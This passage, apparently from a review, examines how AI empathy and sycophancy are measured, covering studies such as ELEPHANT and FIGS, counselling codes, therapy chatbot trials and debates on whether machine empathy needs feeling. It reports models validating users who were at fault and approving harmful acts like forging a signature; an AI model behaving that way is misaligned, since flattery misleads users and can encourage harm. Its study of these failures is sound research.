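### Validation when the user is in the wrong

Many questions about personal life have no correct answer to check against. For these, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured "social sycophancy", or protecting the user's face too much. One measure counts replies that validate the user's emotions or point of view, as in "You're right to feel this way". The researchers tested 11 models, the newest being GPT-5, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

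On 3,027 requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. This could just mean that the models are kinder, so the researchers also tested them on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases. The models still validated these users 50 percentage points more often than people did.

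*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports human validation rates of 19.3% for general advice and 6.7% for people in the wrong, under the same judging instructions. If those figures are right, the average model validated about 57% of the people in the wrong. Humans therefore validated users about two-thirds less often when the user was at fault, while the models did so only about a fifth less often. The human comparison is harsh, though, because it uses the top-voted comments on a forum known for blunt verdicts, and a friend might well be gentler.

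The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | General advice: points above people | User in the wrong: points above people | Validated both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 76 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 45 | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 45 | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 | −1 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 71 | 81% |

GPT-4o and Gemini look almost the same on general advice alone. But Gemini validated people in the wrong about as rarely as the human commenters did, while GPT-4o validated them even more often than it validated people seeking general advice.

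The last column comes from 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit had sided with the person who posted. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and Cheng and colleagues gave both versions to each model. On average, the models validated both sides in about 60% of conflicts, the rate expected if they validated 77% of messages regardless of content (0.77 × 0.77). Validating both sides isn't always a mistake, since both people in a quarrel can be hurt. But when the models had to give a one-word verdict, they told both sides that they were not at fault in 48% of conflicts, which is a clearer failure. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for the smallest Llama. In a short course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found less of this in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

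Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that *ELEPHANT* treats acknowledging a feeling as a kind of sycophancy, so a reply can score worse for warmth that the user deserves. One of *ELEPHANT*'s examples of a sycophantic reply supports this objection. GPT-4o told someone who wanted payment for a week of caring for a sibling that it was understandable to feel upset, which would be a good way to begin a reply that goes on to disagree.

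Another study avoids most of this problem by counting approval of what the user did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of the user's actions in 51% of cases where Reddit commenters had blamed the user. The models also approved in 47% of cases where the user described something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

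The same study separated approval from tone in an experiment with 804 people. They imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral one. Approval raised their belief that they were right by about two points on a seven-point scale. The warm style had no significant effect on this belief or on their willingness to make amends. Participants also rated the approving replies higher in quality, so a recipient's good rating is not evidence that a reply served them well.

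### Two models with the same empathy percentage

A constructed example shows what an empathy percentage misses. Suppose 200 people write to a chatbot about 100 quarrels, one person from each side. In one quarrel, a user writes, "I read my sister's diary because she'd been acting strangely, and now she won't speak to me." Here are two replies:

- Model A: "I'm so sorry, it hurts to be shut out. You were only looking out for her."
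- Model B: "I'm so sorry, it hurts to be shut out. But the diary was private, and I'd start by apologising."

When the sister writes in, both models tell her she had every right to expect privacy. A third model, C, is just as sympathetic but sides with the user about half the time, regardless of who is at fault.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that express empathy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
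| Takes the user's side when the user was wronged | 90% | 90% | 48% |
| Takes the user's side when the user did wrong | 90% | 6% | 48% |
| Takes the user's side overall | 90% | 48% | 48% |
| Gap between wronged users and wrongdoers | 0 points | 84 points | 0 points |

The empathy percentage is the same for all three. Counting how often each model takes the user's side separates A from B but makes B and C look identical. The measure that picks out B is the gap:

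gap = approval rate when approval fits − approval rate when it doesn't

To calculate it, researchers need cases in which most people agree on who was at fault, and they need to count approval separately from sympathy. A judge that counted "it hurts to be shut out" as validation would give B no credit for disagreeing in the next sentence.

The gap should appear alongside the empathy percentage, because a model that gave correct verdicts without any kind words would also have a large gap.

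### The user's identity and beliefs

Experimenters can also keep the problem the same and change who has it. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel et al., 2024) audited GPT-4's replies to people seeking mental health support. Replies to Black posters scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy, and replies to Asian posters 5% to 17% lower, than replies to posters who were White or whose race was unknown. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a slightly lower score might only mean fewer stock phrases. But people in distress don't need less empathy because of their race, so adjustment to each person's needs is a poor explanation for the difference.

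*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), a later test of the same kind, gave models the same emotional experience with users of different ages, genders and cultures, and found that the models' empathy varied substantially. But the models' task was to tailor the reply to the user, so some variation was intended. A teenager and a 70-year-old who have both failed a driving test may need different replies, but it would be more worrying if one got a thoughtful reply and the other a generic one.

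Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, prompted chatbots to show empathy while talking with or about people of 65 identities. Foreign Press' *Conversational Agents Offer Assistance* reports that the chatbots could encourage harmful ideologies, including Nazism, and showed less empathy towards some marginalised groups, such as gay or Muslim people. The study tested how chatbots respond when a developer instructs them to show empathy, so its results may not describe their usual behaviour.

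Sympathy for someone with hateful views can be appropriate. If a user's only friends belong to a neo-Nazi group, a good reply can take the user's loneliness seriously and still reject the group's ideas. Counting empathy doesn't separate that reply from one that praises the group for its loyalty. The models that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested approved of harmful actions 47% of the time, which suggests that indiscriminate support remained a problem, though approving of a harmful act differs from encouraging a harmful ideology.

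### Training for warmth and accuracy together

None of this proves that a warm model has to be less accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of producing warmth reduces accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

In a similar experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples whose tone depended on the task. The replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm where a model might otherwise just agree with the user. They also trained models on a version that was warm throughout. On a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure, the models with a varied tone scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones. The test had only 125 questions, but the varied tone scored higher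 for all three models. Sycophancy was harder to reduce. Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still agreed with the user about nine times out of ten.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer validating replies where people had validated the user, and non-validating replies where they hadn't. Its validation of people in the wrong fell from 58 points above the human rate to 3 points below it. On general advice, the training overcorrected somewhat, taking validation from 59 points above the human rate to 12 below. Telling GPT-4o to be less validating where appropriate instead raised its validation of people in the wrong from 76 to 92 points above the human rate.

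The best recent evidence comes from *FIGS*, which tested eight models from 2026. Over five messages, simulated users pressed each model to agree with them. A judge gave one score for sycophancy and another for failing to acknowledge, or distorting, what the user had shared. For the second score, the judge ignored the warm words and checked whether the rest of the reply still addressed the person, so a model could not easily pass with a stock phrase.

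Pulipaka and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt, one that put accuracy first, and one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Poor acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
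| GPT-6-Astra: ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra: accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra: both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking only for accuracy made the models colder. Asking for both reduced sycophancy by more than half in these two models without worsening their acknowledgement, although the accuracy-first prompt reduced it further. The absolute rates probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. They also tuned the combined prompt against their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

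Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training this balance into a model by using the judge's two scores as a reward. The scores would stop being a reliable test, as with the classifiers that both rewarded and scored the counselling chatbots.

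## Counselling sessions, longer conversations and outcomes

A high empathy score matters to the person being helped only if it comes with a benefit, such as less depression or a solved problem. Psychotherapy researchers have studied the link between empathy and outcomes in human therapists for decades. How empathetic a therapist seems overall predicts how well clients do, but the number of empathetic responses the therapist makes hardly predicts it.

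### Empathy and outcome in human therapy

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a moderate correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33). The correlation varied considerably between studies. In 2011, Elliott and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.31 in a smaller set of studies. If empathy and outcome both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 59% of clients whose therapist has above-average empathy do better than average, compared with 41% of other clients.

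The link between empathy and outcome also depends on who judges the empathy. Clients' ratings predicted outcome better than therapists' or observers', according to Psyciencia, a psychology site that summarised the 2018 analysis. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two earlier meta-analyses with the same result. In cancer care, *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found almost no correlation (0.12) between patients' and doctors' ratings of the doctor's empathy. Only the patients' ratings were linked to lower anxiety and greater satisfaction.

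Some of the clients' advantage may not be real. A client who feels better may remember the therapist more kindly, and the same person often rates both the empathy and the outcome.

In another result from 2018, measures of empathic accuracy (how correctly a therapist reads the client) predicted outcomes less well than clients', observers' or therapists' impressions of the therapist's empathy. Accuracy may matter less than whether clients feel understood, or the accuracy tests may capture only a narrow skill.

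### Counting reflections

The 2018 analysis used impressions of empathy rather than counts of empathetic responses. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) looked at counts in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*. They pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients to test whether sessions and treatments went better when therapists used more empathic reflections, which are responses meant to show that the therapist understands what the client has expressed.

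| What the researchers compared with reflections | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| What happened within the session | 0.02 |
| Ratings after the session | 0.01 |
| Outcome after therapy | 0.03 |

The 95% interval for outcome after therapy runs from −0.06 to 0.13, entirely below the interval for overall empathy. Complex reflections, which add a guess about unspoken meaning, did no better than simple ones.

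These figures may be too close to zero, because the researchers entered a zero whenever a study reported only that a result was not significant. But the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The true correlations could therefore be lower than these figures.

Two moments from one client's therapy, each counted as one reflection, suggest why the count fails. In one, the client describes learning to stand up for herself and worries about going too far. The therapist sums this up as a healthy balance between taking control and being too aggressive, and the client nods and agrees. In the other, the therapist guesses at the reason for the client's feelings of failure. The client says nothing, sighs, waits nearly nine more seconds and says no.

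Elliott and colleagues recommend paying close attention to how the client reacts and correcting inaccurate reflections. A count that ignores the client's next turn can't show whether the therapist does this. Good therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, so reflections could help every time and still be just as common in bad sessions as in good ones.

### How motivational interviewing is scored

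Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for making a change, such as drinking less. Researchers usually score it with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), by labelling what the counsellor does and then converting the labels into summary scores.

Suppose a client says, "I know I should quit smoking, but it's the only break I get all day." A simple reflection stays close to the words: "Smoking is your only break." A complex reflection adds meaning: "You might manage without the cigarettes, but not without ten minutes to yourself." If a counsellor makes twelve reflections, six of them complex, and asks six questions, the two main counts are:

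- complex reflections / all reflections = 6 / 12 = 50%
- reflections / questions = 12 / 6 = 2

Both would count as good. The thresholds for "fair" and "good" are 40% and 50% on the first score, and 1 and 2 on the second. The complex reflection would still count as one even if the client answered, "No, I just like smoking".

MITI also includes overall ratings. *Rate My Therapist* used an older version to rate 200 counselling sessions. Raters gave each session a single empathy score from 1 to 7, based on their overall impression, and their agreement was moderate (0.60, where 1 is perfect). Such ratings are closer than counts of reflections to the measures that predicted outcomes in the 2018 meta-analysis.

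### Language models on the same codes

Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, applied MITI to ten language models. The three best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3, then wrote new counsellor lines for 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients in India.

| Who wrote the counsellor's lines | Complex share of reflections | Reflections per question | Typical words per turn |
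|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist, speaking live | 39% | 1.2 | 7 |
| The three models | 96% to 99% | 2.8 to 8.7 | 27 to 46 |

By these thresholds, the psychiatrist falls just below "fair" on complex reflections and the models score far above "good". Jha and colleagues warn that the difference may be an artefact of the measure. Sometimes "yeah" is the most natural and helpful response, but MITI has no code for it.

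The models' replies also never affected the rest of the conversation. For each turn, Jha and colleagues showed the model the original conversation up to that point, asked for one reply, and then went back to the original for the next turn. In one session, a patient describes finding his father drunk in the morning, and the psychiatrist asks whether he had ever wanted to drink like that himself. The patient says no, he was into sports and didn't touch alcohol until after he graduated. Gemini replaced the psychiatrist's question with a remark about how disturbing the memory must be. If the patient had heard that remark instead, he might never have mentioned sports, but the transcript still includes his original answer.

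The counts can miss repetition, as Gemma's replies in the same session show. In three consecutive turns, it tells the patient that the experience was upsetting and left him feeling helpless and angry. This is partly because Gemma was not given its own earlier replies. A coder can still count each version as a complex reflection, though a patient who heard all three would probably doubt that anyone was listening.

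Models do worse when they have to hold the whole conversation. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o talked with actors for 45 minutes. The model averaged 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on MITI's two overall ratings, below the thresholds of 3 and 3.5 for fair competence. That study used a simpler prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

Scores from other studies are all over the place:

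- *CAMI* (2025) reports 82.4% complex reflections for one language-model counsellor and treats this as possible overuse. All the counsellors it tested relied too much on questions.
- Hu and colleagues, whom Jha and colleagues also cite, rewrote counsellors' lines with three Chinese models in 2025. Only 24% to 31% of the reflections were complex, with 1.1 to 1.3 reflections per question.
- *KMI* (2025), a set of 1,000 generated Korean dialogues, has 1.8 reflections per question. Its figure for complex reflections is 36%, but that is a share of everything the therapist says, so it can't be compared with the others.

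Developers can also train a model to score better. In *MIThinker* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the ratio of reflections to questions beyond what imitation alone had achieved. The evaluation treats a higher ratio as better, with no upper limit. A higher ratio might be a reasonable goal for a trainee who asks one question after another, but pursuing it could make conversations worse with a model that already produces eight reflections per question.

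### Which behaviours go with better sessions

Motivational interviewing is meant to change behaviour, so its preferred technique may not be the most important one for someone who mainly wants comfort. Inaba (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reflection* on 6,589 hour-long counselling sessions in Japanese. Professional counsellors and trainees chatted by text with a partner who played the client and afterwards rated the session on 20 items, for a total of up to 100 points.

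Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each of the 306,495 counsellor utterances one of eleven labels. On a sample of 318, it agreed with two crowdworkers (kappas of 0.71 and 0.69) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.67). Gemini also rated the client's distress from 0 to 3 throughout, so that Inaba could compare the two halves of each session.

A counsellor's remark counts as an "affirmation" here only if it praises something about the client, such as a strength or an effort, as in "It took nerve to go back after failing twice." "That must have been painful" counts as a reflection instead.

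The table compares the best-rated third of sessions with the worst-rated third. The numbers per session are calculated from Inaba's totals. In the last column, a negative correlation means that distress fell more in sessions with a larger share of that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of utterances: best third | Worst third | Number per session: best third | Worst third | Correlation with change in distress |
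|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 9.9% | 6.5% | 5.2 | 2.7 | −0.20 |
| Reflection | 20.4% | 18.4% | 10.7 | 7.5 | 0.02 |
| Suggestion | 7.6% | 6.3% | 4.0 | 2.6 | −0.13 |
| Questions, open and closed | 29.3% | 37.4% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0.08 (open), 0.13 (closed) |

Affirmation had the clearest link to both measures of quality. Reflection was only slightly more common in the best sessions and had almost no link to distress.

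Counsellors asked about 15 questions per session in both the better-rated and the worst-rated sessions. Questions were a larger share of their utterances in the worst-rated sessions, by eight percentage points, because counsellors in the better-rated sessions wrote more (53 utterances, against 41) and most of the extra utterances were not questions. Inaba suggests that the larger share may reflect a reliance on gathering information, but since the counts were similar, asking fewer questions might not address the difference between the groups.

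These results do not prove that affirmation helps. A correlation of −0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in distress change, and skilled counsellors may affirm more while helping in other ways. To address that possibility, Inaba compared sessions held by the same counsellor, and those with ten percentage points more affirmation tended to score about nine points higher out of 100. Counsellors were also slightly more likely to use affirmation right after a client expressed more distress, which is some evidence against the explanation that they praise clients who are already feeling better.

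Gemini labelled both the affirmations and the distress, so its mistakes on one could be related to its mistakes on the other. The clients' ratings don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. When Inaba trained a simple model on the Japanese sessions and tested it on ESConv, its predictions correlated at only −0.07 with the change in people's emotional intensity, which is in the right direction but too weak to be of much use.

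These results would make a poor target for chatbots, because the counsellors were human and presumably praised people who had done something to deserve it. A chatbot could double its affirmations by telling every user that they are brave. Inaba makes the same point and calls for separating praise for specific efforts from generic praise, which could become sycophantic.

### What a single reply leaves out

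Readers' ratings of single replies can't show whether a chatbot remembers what a user said earlier or notices that it has annoyed them. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from users themselves over longer conversations. For about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company brought their own tasks and problems to one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. After each conversation, they rated every reply and then the whole conversation on seven aspects of empathy. The study collected 695 conversations, which averaged ten turns.

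When users rated at least one reply as poor on any aspect, they scored the whole conversation's empathy 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the model, the user and the topic. The unadjusted gap was large, at 1.14 standard deviations. Simply averaging the reply scores would suggest a smaller gap. For example, if nine replies score 4 and one scores 1, the average falls by only 0.3 points. Part of the association may come from irritated users marking everything down, since the same person gave both ratings within minutes.

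A high success rate on single replies is less reassuring in longer conversations. If 95% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable and its failures are independent, about 40% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Users' comments help explain what went wrong. One person, worried about making progress on several projects, received seven suggestions and replied that this was rather overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more. A classifier given only this second reply would probably rate the apology favourably. The user rated the reply poor and called the empathy superficial, because the chatbot had apologised for the problem while continuing it.

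Another user was upset about suing a sister. The chatbot said that it was really sorry but couldn't help, and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person. The user accepted the recommendation but objected to the opening, describing it as a cry for help met with "I can't help you". Someone else, who had mentioned cutting a dog's walks short, felt heard when the chatbot brought this up later. The chatbot expressed no sympathy when it did so, but it showed that it had kept track of what the user said.

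Average reply length made no significant difference to the ratings. GPT-4 scored higher when the prompt asked for all seven aspects of empathy, so instructions can help, though users still found some replies poor. Ratings of the seven aspects rose and fell together, so they may largely reflect one general impression, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

Automatic scoring was not accurate enough to replace users' ratings. GPT-4o matched the user's overall rating in 48.7% of conversations, while always answering "very good" would have matched in 47%. Its scores still had a modest correlation with users' ratings (0.37).

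The sample limits what we can conclude about counselling, because fewer than a third of the conversations were about personal issues and the chatbots are several generations old. But newer systems still have related problems. *Steering the Compass* (2026) describes chatbot counsellors that stall the session by repeatedly asking about events and feelings the client has already explained, though each question could be a good one the first time.

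### Therapy sessions scored on a human scale

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, scored complete therapy sessions with a chatbot on a scale that researchers use for human therapists. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate problems, such as anxiety about presentations, each had one session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

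*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes 30-minute sessions in which a second model signalled when the chatbot should move on to the next phase. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 counts as competent. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of its 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

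The overall difference was −0.30 standard deviations, but it depended on the human studies:

| Human studies in the comparison | Chatbot's difference from therapists |
|---|---|
| All (17 comparisons) | −0.30 |
| High quality (6) | −0.08, not significant |
| Medium quality (5) | +0.52 |

If the chatbot roughly tied with therapists in the best studies and beat them in the middling ones, its overall deficit must come from the remaining six, which presumably had the weakest methods. So the study gives little reason to think the chatbot was less competent on average. It doesn't show that they were equally competent either, because the human therapists saw different clients and different raters scored them.

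The total combines two opposite results. The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, which include conveying empathy, validating feelings and working together with the client, but worse on the techniques specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding students to their own discoveries, and adapting its methods to the individual.

We would expect roughly this pattern from a system that has learned how a caring therapist sounds but doesn't make enough use of what the client tells it. The pattern could also arise because the raters knew they were scoring an AI, because text may make warmth easier to recognise than good technique, or because half an hour is a short time to find someone's key beliefs. Still, an empathy score alone would have made this chatbot look better than the therapists, and its weakness was in the part that depends most on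 the particular client.

Psychiatric News (2025) reports on an older comparison with a similar split, in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and an experienced psychiatrist each held a typed 45-minute session with the same role-playing patient. Of 75 mental health professionals and trainees who read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved, 43% rated the psychiatrist very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that the two received similar ratings for understanding the patient's inner world. But 24% of raters gave the human a high score for guided discovery, compared with 12% for the AI, and they found the AI more rigid and impersonal. This is weak evidence because it involves only one psychiatrist and one pretend patient, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

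The models in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) answered up to 96% of licensing exam questions correctly, so their difficulty in conversation isn't a lack of textbook knowledge. They relied on validation and reflection regardless of what the user needed, instead of questioning a belief or offering another way of looking at it. Giving them structured clinical knowledge had an effect of only about 1%.

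### What the Therabot trial can establish

A counselling session may look competent and still leave the client no better off. To find out whether a chatbot reduces symptoms, researchers need to randomly assign people to use it or not, then compare the groups. Heinz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Therabot, a chatbot whose language model was further trained on therapy dialogues written under expert guidance.

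According to The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, the trial randomly assigned 210 people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use it, and they could continue for another four weeks without prompts.

*Blocking the Reflection* reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety and that users formed a working bond with it. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* adds that concerns about weight had also fallen after eight weeks, relative to the waiting list. Because participants were assigned at random, these differences are hard to attribute to people with better prospects choosing the chatbot.

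But the trial compared a whole package with a waiting list. Therabot's users got empathetic wording along with exercises based on CBT, a daily reminder to work on their problems, something to talk to at any hour, and the hope that it would help. People on a waiting list get none of this and may put off other efforts while they wait.

Suppose that depression scores fall by 2 points on a waiting list, by 5 with a chatbot that offers exercises in plain language, and by 6 with one that adds warm language. A trial comparing the warm chatbot with the waiting list would show a benefit of 4 points. Only 1 of those points would be due to the warmth, and researchers could learn this only by also testing the plain chatbot.

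### Separating technique from wording

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to assessments only. Comparing the two chatbots tests technique better than comparing either with assessments only, because ChatGPT is also fluent and friendly. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since the two systems could differ in tone as well as method.

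APsA's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* points out that Woebot, an older chatbot, delivers CBT from a script and so can't compose a new reply to fit a user's story. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more among students who used Woebot for two weeks than among students who received only information, though anxiety did not differ significantly. A chatbot can therefore provide some short-term benefit without composing replies for the individual, but warmth may still matter, because a script can also be warm.

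None of these trials varied the empathetic wording alone. A trial that did would give everyone the same exercises from the same model and change only the sentences around them. One group would get plain language, a second would get stock sympathy such as "That sounds really hard", and a third would get replies fitted to what each person had written. If the second group did better than the first, that would suggest that warm phrases help. An improvement in only the third group would suggest that fitting the replies to the person helps.

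### Dependence and loneliness

Warm wording could also do harm over time, for example if people came to rely on a chatbot and saw less of their friends. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) interviewed people with mental health disorders who use language models. One had treated the chatbot as a friend for about four months. Another called it a friend because "I know it'll never lie to me", which is more trust than any current chatbot deserves. But participants also described getting help, such as breaking anxious thoughts into manageable steps. Interviews like these can't show whether such people become more or less lonely, or whether the empathetic wording attracts them.

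The ratings in *SENSE-7* can be read in the same two ways. Users who found a chatbot more empathetic were also keener to use it again for the same task (a correlation of 0.60). That is simply satisfaction if the user wants help with a presentation, but it might be the start of a problem if the user has stopped calling friends. Suh and colleagues warn that simulated empathy may encourage inappropriate emotional reliance, but they did not measure reliance or loneliness. Doing so would require randomly assigning how warm the replies are, following users for months, and asking them about their other relationships as well as the chatbot.

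## Whether anything behind the words tracks the user's feelings

When a chatbot correctly names what a user feels, the model may encode the feeling, meaning that its internal activity differs for embarrassment and, say, fear. It may use that information when it writes the reply. It may also feel something itself. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | What it would take to show it |
|---|---|
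| The model encodes the user's feeling | Researchers can read the feeling, as the user reports it, from the model's internal activity, and do so better than from the words alone |
| The model uses it in replying | Changing that internal activity while the message stays the same changes the reply to match |
| The model feels something | A well-supported theory of which systems have experiences, and evidence that the model meets its conditions |

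A model could encode the user's feelings without using that information in its response. Even if it does use the information, it may not feel anything itself. Philosophers and psychologists have argued mostly about whether AI can feel, and whether it matters if it can't.

### Arguments about whether empathy requires feeling

In 2022, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued that AI cannot, even in principle, replace human empathy in health care. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, and Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, both discuss the argument, which runs roughly like this:

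1. Patients benefit from a clinician's empathy partly because it conveys genuine care.
2. Genuine care requires conscious attention to the patient and a real motive to help.
3. AI has no experiences of its own.
4. So AI may identify what a patient feels, but it can't replace the clinician's empathy.

Perry's 2023 commentary, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, starts from the finding that people like AI's empathy until they learn where it came from. It explains this as follows:

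1. People value empathy because it shows that someone shares their joy or pain and has chosen to spend limited time and effort on them.
2. AI shares no feelings, and its replies cost it no time or emotional effort.
3. So people who know that AI wrote a reply can't get from it what they value in empathy.

(Perry's 2026 account of empathy as a sign of future support develops the point about cost.)

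Tagesson and Stenseke, in a published reply to Perry, object that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. They give the example of a parent, whose empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't think it's genuine. That seems right, but the parent does care, so the example doesn't show that empathy from a machine that may not care is valuable.

They also argue that attitudes can change. In an experiment they cite, people who heard that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic than did people who heard that it was manipulative or had no motive. This is a good reason to doubt that people will always reject AI's empathy. But it also means that describing an AI as caring can make it seem more empathetic, whether or not the description is true.

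On the effort empathy takes, Tagesson and Stenseke cite a study in which people became more empathetic after learning that empathy is unlimited. They doubt that recipients would value this empathy less, though the result they describe concerns the people giving it. They accept that today's chatbots make nobody feel special because they respond warmly to everyone, and suggest waiting for personalised systems that put one person first. But a company could run a million of these, each for a different user, and it's unclear how much being put first would mean when the system never had anyone else to choose.

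Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, set aside the question of whether AI's empathy is real and judge it by its effects:

1. Feeling heard and cared for is good for people.
2. Expressions of empathy can make people feel this way, whatever lies behind them.
3. AI produces such expressions well and doesn't get tired.
4. So AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives, if users know the source and the benefits outweigh the harms.

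Inzlicht and colleagues' informal tests also suggested that ChatGPT was equally empathetic towards different groups. The later audit of GPT-4 counts against this, because it found less empathetic replies to Black and Asian posters. Inzlicht and colleagues also feared that unconditional empathy would encourage bad behaviour, and the studies of sycophancy have since found model replies that approved of harmful actions. They leave open whether people feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them, so their argument is compatible with much of Perry's.

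Schaich Borg and Read argue that the abilities an empathetic AI needs depend on its job. They list 17 distinctions that definitions of empathy draw and apply them to three medical uses. Some of the results are:

| Ability | Answering medical questions | Assisting an elderly or disabled person | Providing care that makes a patient feel truly cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the person feels | Useful | Needed | Needed |
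| Knowing what the person can see and hear | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Being motivated to help | Imitation may be useful | Imitation may be useful | Needed |
| Being conscious of the person's state | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The last column is based on the assumption that patients benefit from this kind of care only if the carer has real feelings. Schaich Borg and Read acknowledge that future research may find otherwise. Their approach is useful because it replaces an argument about what empathy really means with questions researchers can test.

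Experiments could settle several of these disputes by showing whether patients do worse when they know that their carer feels nothing, whether people mind less after months of use, and whether personalised systems seem more genuine. Perry's conclusion already looks too strong for short exchanges, since people in Yin and colleagues' experiment felt as heard by a correctly labelled AI as by a correctly labelled human. But experiments cannot settle whether we should reserve the word "empathy" for beings that feel.

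### People who feel empathy but don't express it

If wording were a good sign of feeling, people who feel more empathy would express more of it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* tested this with 968 people. Each had three short text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer. Participants filled in questionnaires about their general empathy and rated themselves after each conversation. An LLM judge scored their messages for three good habits, such as validating emotions, and three bad ones, such as giving unwanted advice.

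The questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the judge's scores. People's ratings of how much they had empathised in that conversation did no better. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge found that only 9% had done so effectively.

Coaching raised overall scores within minutes, by 0.98 standard deviations with feedback from an AI coach, 0.55 with two videos lasting a minute or less, and 1.26 with both. The coach taught people what to say and didn't try to make them feel more. Independent raters tended to prefer the conversations that the judge scored higher. The researchers estimate that a rater would prefer a coached reply about two-thirds of the time, although their statistical model implies about 58% for a gain of that size.

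The participants were comforting a fictional character played by an AI, so some may have reported more empathy than they felt. Empathy questionnaires also partly measure how people like to see themselves. But if the result is even roughly right, wording is an imperfect sign of feeling in humans too, since someone who is deeply moved may write clumsily and a polished message may reflect a recent lesson.

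People differ from chatbots here because we have reasons besides their words to believe that they feel, including their similarity to us, their faces and what they do afterwards. A chatbot's user usually has only the wording to judge by. Researchers can learn more by comparing the feeling the model infers with the one the person reports, or by examining the model itself.

### Comparing a model's reading with the person's own report

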